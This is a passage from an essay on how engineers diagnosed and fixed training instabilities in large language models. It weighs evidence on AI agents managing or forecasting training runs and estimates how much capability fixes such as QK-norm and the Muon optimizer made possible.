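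The middle view seems right. These engineers and researchers understand a good deal about the process that produces the weights but very little about what the weights encode. If "understanding its own weights" means knowing what they encode, the cases show that people can fix serious training problems without that knowledge.

### What an AI would need

An AI that took over this work would need about the same things as the engineers: the training code, logs from the run, permission to record new quantities, and computing time to test changes on small models. It would also need to know how optimizers and number formats behave. It wouldn't need to inspect its own weights, because the unstable network would usually be a different one.

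Deciding what to measure is probably the hardest part. A maximum logit is easy to record once someone has thought of it, but a network has an enormous number of quantities to measure. Users of flash attention knew for more than two years that training runs failed, and how to avoid the failures, before anyone found the right sum to examine.

Some monitoring doesn't require AI. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that monitors the loss and gradient norm and treats a fivefold increase in either as a sign of a fault. If the values are abnormal and the cause is unclear, the system suspends training and runs further checks. Such rules can detect a failure quickly but don't explain why it happened.

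Researchers have begun to give language models some of this work. In *Interactive Training* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini read a summary of recent losses and learning rates at every step of a run that started with a learning rate of 0.005, which was far too high. The model could double the rate, halve it or leave it alone, and it lowered the rate in time for the run to recover. This shows that a language model can monitor and adjust a training run, but the test was easy because there was one obvious fault and only one setting to change.

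In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more options. They trained a small language model on only 2,000 stories so that it would overfit, meaning it would memorize the stories and do worse on new ones. GPT-5.4 could adjust the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and the importance of a side task within fixed limits, but it couldn't change the model's weights, architecture or code. It recorded a prediction for each change and later received the results.

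The final loss on new stories averaged 0.900 with GPT-5.4 in charge and 1.971 without it. The same system also improved the training of a simulated robot arm under two opposite faults. The share of safe successes rose from 41.3 to 70.5 percent when the training settings were too cautious, and from 12.1 to 76.4 percent when they were too aggressive. These are large improvements, but Rao and Advani planted the faults themselves and ran each condition only three times. They didn't compare GPT-5.4 with methods designed for each kind of fault, so a simple rule might have done as well.

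Other systems look for faults in the hardware. In *SIGMA* (2025), language-model agents propose that a particular machine is causing a problem, then request detailed measurements to check. This relies on the assumption that healthy machines doing the same job should have similar readings, and that each machine's readings should stay close to its past values. This is statistical inspection, much like comparing the largest logit across heads or over time.

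AI has also found faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. The cause was a software setting, not a numerical instability inside the network, but the method resembles Qiu and Yao's search, which replaced one operation at a time.

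One AI agent has improved QK-norm. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment on a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that, applied together to a larger model, made training 11 percent faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) describes one of these changes. The agent noticed that Karpathy's QK-norm had no multiplier, which made attention too diffuse, so it added one.

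This was a useful correction to an expert's code, but the idea wasn't new, since Henry and colleagues had included such a multiplier in 2020. The agent may have learned it from published work, and Karpathy said the improvements weren't groundbreaking research. Still, the example counts against the claim that an AI has to understand a model's weights to improve it, because the agent changed the training code and checked whether the model got better.

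### Can AI anticipate what a change will do?

Trying changes one after another works for small models, but large runs are too expensive for that. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, distinguish three levels at which a model can know a component of training: describing it, implementing it, and predicting its effect on a run. They argue that a system that improves its own training would need to predict effects, because testing a change costs much more than proposing one.

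The test used 682 real training runs. Each language model was given the first 20 percent of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best curve-fitting program. They had a clearer advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning.

A separate experiment tested forecasts that couldn't be made from the early loss curve alone. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models with and without freezing the token embeddings from step 150 onwards. The forecasting models saw only the part of each run before the freeze, plus a description of the planned change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead when the freeze began would have been right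 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

By de Regt's standard, this is a sign of understanding, since the models correctly predicted the effect of a change without running it. But freezing embeddings is a fairly simple change, and the models' performance was uneven. When the strongest models were given two completed curves and two sets of settings, they matched them correctly 82 to 86 percent of the time. When Zhao and colleagues instead matched them using the models' own forecasts, accuracy was close to chance.

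Letting the models open files, run code and search the literature usually changed their forecasting skill only slightly, but showing GPT-5.6 Sol three related runs reduced its error by 39 percent. An AI that manages training would therefore benefit from a good archive of past runs, which would give it something like a senior engineer's experience.

Companies report that agents are also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong decision, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the human or a model had suggested the better next step. The best model available in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. The company deliberately chose moments when people had done badly,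 so the results don't show that the models have better judgment than people overall.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers increasingly use agents to watch training runs and solve technical problems, though people still set the priorities. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

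Anthropic says that most progress between major new ideas happens when "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Most fixes for unstable training were found this way, and the evidence suggests that AI can already do much of the fixing and trying. It is less good at predicting failures early. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models could tell 100 runs that later failed from 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2 percent of the planned run away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it was 10 percent away, the figure for the language models was between 61 and 67 percent.

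With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the language models caught 36 percent of the failures, and a conventional statistical program caught 41 percent. These forecasts relied mainly on the kind of curve that also misled human engineers in several cases. Huang and colleagues' monitors responded before the loss did because they track what happens inside the network, so an AI with access to such measurements might do considerably better.

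## How much capability the fixes made possible

A training fix can make models more capable in four ways. It can avoid wasting computing power on failed runs, allow a better optimizer or a higher learning rate, allow training or inference in fewer bits, or lower the loss directly. Most of the fixes do more than one of these.

| Gain | Cases that provide it | Size, where someone has measured it |
|---|---|---|
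| Less wasted computing | Loss spikes, QK-norm, QK-Clip, z-loss, flash attention | About 1% for typical rollbacks, up to a whole run for a divergence |
| Better optimizers and higher learning rates | QK-norm, QK-Clip, z-loss, gated attention | Muon needs roughly 10 to 50% less computing than AdamW |
| Fewer bits | Outlier features, attention sinks, flash attention | About half the memory in 8 bits |
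| Lower loss | Gated attention, and QK-norm in small models | Perplexity about 4% lower with gates |

The gain from using fewer bits is the easiest to see. LLM.int8() nearly halved the memory a large model needs. This doesn't make the model more capable, but it lets people run a larger model on the same hardware. The direct effect on the loss is also fairly well measured, and most of it comes from gated attention. The other two gains are harder to estimate because they depend on what would have happened in runs that nobody did.

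### Computing time lost to rollbacks

PaLM's roughly 20 rollbacks, which *COPUS* describes, each made the team repeat about 100 steps. Suppose a run of 250,000 steps has 24 such rollbacks. The share of the work it repeats is

$$\frac{24 \times 100}{250{,}000} = 0.96\%$$

If the run cost $5.6 million, like DeepSeek-V3's, the rollbacks would waste about $54,000.

Longer rollbacks waste more training steps. LLM360's largest K2-Horizon model had 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps, and one went back about 3,500 steps. If all 40 had been that long, they would have repeated 31 percent of the run. Most were probably shorter, but 69 percent of the spikes in the first phase of *K2-Horizon* fell on branches that the developers discarded, so the rollbacks could easily have wasted more than 1 percent of the run.

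Prevention can also slow training. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on a small mixture-of-experts model, describes a test that changed only QK-norm. Adding it slightly lowered the training loss and prevented a large jump in the gradient norm, but reduced training speed by almost 10 percent. That is about ten times the slowdown from the 24 rollbacks. It would not have been worthwhile just to prevent short rollbacks, yet the developers used QK-norm.

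### Failed runs and timid ones

Losing a whole run is much worse. Suppose each attempt fails with probability $p$ after completing a fraction $q$ of its steps, and the developers then start again from the beginning. On average, they will have $p/(1-p)$ failures before they succeed, so the expected cost, measured in successful runs, is

$$1 + \frac{q\,p}{1-p}$$

A one-in-five chance of failing halfway would add 12.5 percent to the run's compute on average, 13 times as much as the rollbacks added. A failure would also delay the developers by months.

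*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes sudden jumps in the gradient norm of an earlier Olmo model, often followed by loss spikes. As the norm slowly grew over the run, the jumps became more frequent. The developers concluded that these problems would eventually lead to divergence and make training at larger scales impossible. If they were right, the fixes made the next model possible, and the percentage of training steps saved greatly understates their value.

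Developers can also avoid failures by training more cautiously, as Meta's OPT team did when it lowered the learning rate before restarting after instabilities. Such caution can waste a lot of computing without any visible failure. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe based on GPT-3. A model with 100 million weights then trained up to twice as fast, which means a badly chosen rate can waste half of a run.

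However, that model didn't need QK-norm to train at the better rate. A fix that raises the highest stable learning rate produces a better model only if the best rate was unstable without it. In Rybakov and colleagues' tests, QK-norm raised the limit from 0.006 to 0.04, but this doesn't mean that 0.04 gives a better model. Often the main benefit is probably a margin for error, which matters most in a run too expensive to repeat.

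### Muon's advantage over AdamW

Muon is the best example of an optimizer that stability fixes helped bring into large-scale use. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Moonshot's 16-billion-weight model Moonlight, compared Muon with AdamW, the version of Adam that most large models use. The team trained models smaller than Moonlight at several sizes, fitted curves to the results, and estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss.

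Later comparisons disagree about the size of the saving. *Muon* (2025) reports nearly the same figure, 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computing. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens in models with up to 4 billion weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned both optimizers especially carefully and found that Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that speed, the $10 million run would cost about $9.1 million.

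Wen, Hall and colleagues think that many reported twofold speedups come from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. This is plausible, since tuning AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed. But their largest models were small, so their results don't establish how much Muon saves in a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW in larger models at NVIDIA. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens, scored 58.2 on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro with Muon and 54.5 with AdamW. Its average on coding tests was the same with both. A model with 72 billion weights did better on coding with Muon (63.5 compared with 59.0) but worse on mathematics (80.8 compared with 84.0). Its Muon version also used batches twice as large as the AdamW version's.

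Doubling the batch size lets developers use twice as many processors at once and finish in about half as many steps, provided that the model still learns as much from each token. The total computation stays the same, so counting only operations leaves out the time saved. In the NVIDIA experiments, Muon continued to train well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse.

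Muon also takes more time per step because it makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, found that this extra time could cancel its advantage. In language models with up to 34 million weights, Muon had a lower loss after the same amount of data, but AdamW was 3 to 7 percent better after the same training time. Muon's optimizer steps took more than half of its training time.

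The overhead is much smaller in large models. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to do this calculation, reports that the calculation takes between 2 and 17 percent of training time, depending on the setup. NVIDIA measured a very small slowdown compared with AdamW when it trained Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 processors. Most of the saving should therefore remain in practice, but a poorly optimized program could eliminate a 10 percent advantage.

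### How much of Muon's advantage depends on the fixes

As Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot trained larger models on more text, Muon's lead over AdamW shrank. They noticed that the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing, beyond the range in which bf16 is precise. To fix this, they added weight decay, which the original version of Muon lacked. When they trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either AdamW or Muon without it.

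They also corrected the size of Muon's updates. For a weight matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the typical change to each weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

A matrix whose longer side is 4,096 gets updates half as large as one whose longer side is 1,024. The updates were too small in some matrices and large enough to cause instability in others, so the team multiplied each update by the square root of the longer side. Both fixes relied on measuring norms, and neither required knowing what the weights represented.

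Moonlight then trained on 5.7 trillion tokens without QK-Clip, which Moonshot developed later, so Muon didn't need special control of attention logits at 16 billion weights. The logits became a problem in the 53-billion-weight trial before Kimi K2. Other developers now treat this as a known risk. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write that they chose QK-norm mainly for stability, and especially because they were using Muon. Their 400-billion-weight model trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

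In smaller models, however, QK-norm seems to have little to do with Muon's speed advantage over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared results at 1.2 billion weights from one setup with QK-norm and one without. Muon was about 10 percent faster than AdamW in both.

They got a larger gain by controlling the weights themselves. If a normalization layer removes the effect of a matrix's size, only its direction matters. An update of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 0.1 radians, but turns one of length 100 by only 0.01. Growing weights therefore slow learning even if nothing diverges. Their method, Hyperball, keeps each matrix at its starting norm $R$ and also fixes the length of the update:

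$$W_{t+1} = R\;\mathrm{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta R\;\mathrm{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the update that the optimizer proposes, and Normalize divides a matrix by its norm. With this change, Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew in longer runs. This suggests that weight growth reduces efficiency as well as stability, so gains in efficiency are hard to separate from gains in stability.

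SOAP, another optimizer, depended more directly on a stability fix. It uses past gradients to estimate which directions matter, rotates the gradient into those directions, and applies Adam there. The standard implementation updates these directions only about every ten steps, without using the current gradient. Khona and colleagues saw the gradient norm oscillate before the loss spiked. A model with 621 million weights recovered, but one with 8 billion diverged. When they updated the directions at every step and included the current gradient, the spikes disappeared and SOAP did about as well as Muon. The cause resembles Adam's outdated second-moment estimate.

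Stability fixes therefore probably account for little of Muon's saving in small models and much of it in the largest ones. But no single fix seems essential, since weight decay, QK-norm, QK-Clip and fixed norms can all limit growth. Nobody has published a comparison of trillion-weight Muon runs with and without such limits, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain.

### Strong models without the fixes

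Developers have trained strong models without some of these techniques. Llama 3 didn't use QK-norm, and adding QK-norm barely changed the loss in Tao and colleagues' larger models. Marin's first tests of the z-loss showed no benefit. DeepSeek reported that it trained its 671-billion-weight V3 model without any rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. It used AdamW, so it didn't need a fix for the larger logits that Muon produces.

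V3's record is strong evidence that a well-chosen recipe can be enough to keep a very large model's training stable, but it's weaker evidence about later models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes notable instability in the next generation, whose larger model has 1.6 trillion weights. Rollbacks helped only until the loss spikes returned. The developers found that the spikes consistently occurred with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routers seemed to make the outliers worse.

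V4's developers responded with two changes. They limited the numbers inside the feedforward layers, for example by keeping one of the two factors in SwiGLU between −10 and 10. They also chose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, which breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the network. Using the older copy lengthens training by about 20 percent while it is active, so the program turns it on only temporarily after a spike. The developers say they don't yet have a full theoretical explanation for why either method works. V4 also had a new attention design and a new optimizer, so its greater size may not be why it was less stable than V3.

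Simpler substitutes that measure only the loss can also work. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training a 300-billion-weight model with a program that skips an update when the loss spikes and mixes the affected data back into later batches. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate. The paper reports that this reduced the harm from spikes, but that eliminating them completely was difficult.

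It's also hard to tell how much any one fix contributed to a successful model. Olmo 2's developers switched to RMSNorm, moved normalization from the inputs to the outputs of the attention and feedforward layers, and added QK-norm and the z-loss, among other changes. The model's success is evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how the model would have done without any one of the changes. Bertsch and colleagues later found that QK-norm and the position of the other normalization affect each other.

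The Trinity Large run also can't isolate the effect of each fix. Sirovatka and colleagues combined Muon and QK-norm with gated attention and extra normalization. Their first runs had unstable routers, so they also changed how the model balances work among its experts. Any of these changes could have helped prevent spikes, and some may have been unnecessary, but using several precautions at once was sensible with limited time and computing.

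### Whether studies of algorithmic progress can detect them

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold per year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this improvement came from by removing individual innovations from small models and retraining them.

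Algorithmic changes could account for about a 3,360-fold improvement, most of which depends on large amounts of computing. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing computing power better between model size and training data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Improvements whose effects don't depend on scale, such as better activation functions and normalization, together contribute only a factor of 2.6. These figures are quite uncertain because they are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million weights.

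These rates help put Muon's saving in perspective. If algorithms improve by a factor of $r$ per year, a speedup of $s$ is worth

$$12\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

months of progress. At Ho and colleagues' rate, Muon's advantage is worth about one month if it is 1.1-fold and about seven and a half months if it is 1.92-fold. At Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of 2.1-fold per year, the range is one and a half to ten and a half months. Avoiding the 24 rollbacks would be worth three to five days. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the switch to transformers.

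But this method could easily miss the main benefit of a stability fix. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new algorithm as $f(C)$, where the new algorithm needs $C/f(C)$ of compute to match what the old one achieves with $C$. If the old algorithm diverges before it reaches the target, no amount of compute $C$ will get it there, so the gain has no finite value. If it doesn't diverge, a fix that only prevents divergence has a gain of about 1.

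Gundlach and colleagues also used small models with tuned learning rates, which are the least likely to need stability fixes, and they didn't test QK-norm or the z-loss. They acknowledge that RMSNorm and learning rate schedules improved efficiency only modestly but made training considerably more stable, and that flash attention saves time without reducing the number of operations. They also found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with plain gradient descent at batch sizes above 128, which suggests that stability affected even their own comparisons.

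Studies of released models have a different limitation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides improvements on MMLU-Pro among greater scale, progress shared across the industry, techniques specific to one company, and differences between individual models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which roughly doubles the odds and is enough to raise a score of 15 percent to 26 percent.

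Published methods such as QK-norm should count as shared progress in this division, and unpublished ones as company-specific. But GPT-4.5 also used about 5,000 times as much computing as Llama 2 70B. If a stability fix allowed a company to train with that much computing, the study would credit most of the resulting improvement to scale. The data also omit runs that diverged and runs that developers thought too risky to start. To measure what the fixes contributed, researchers would need companies' records of failed runs and abandoned plans, which are rarely public.
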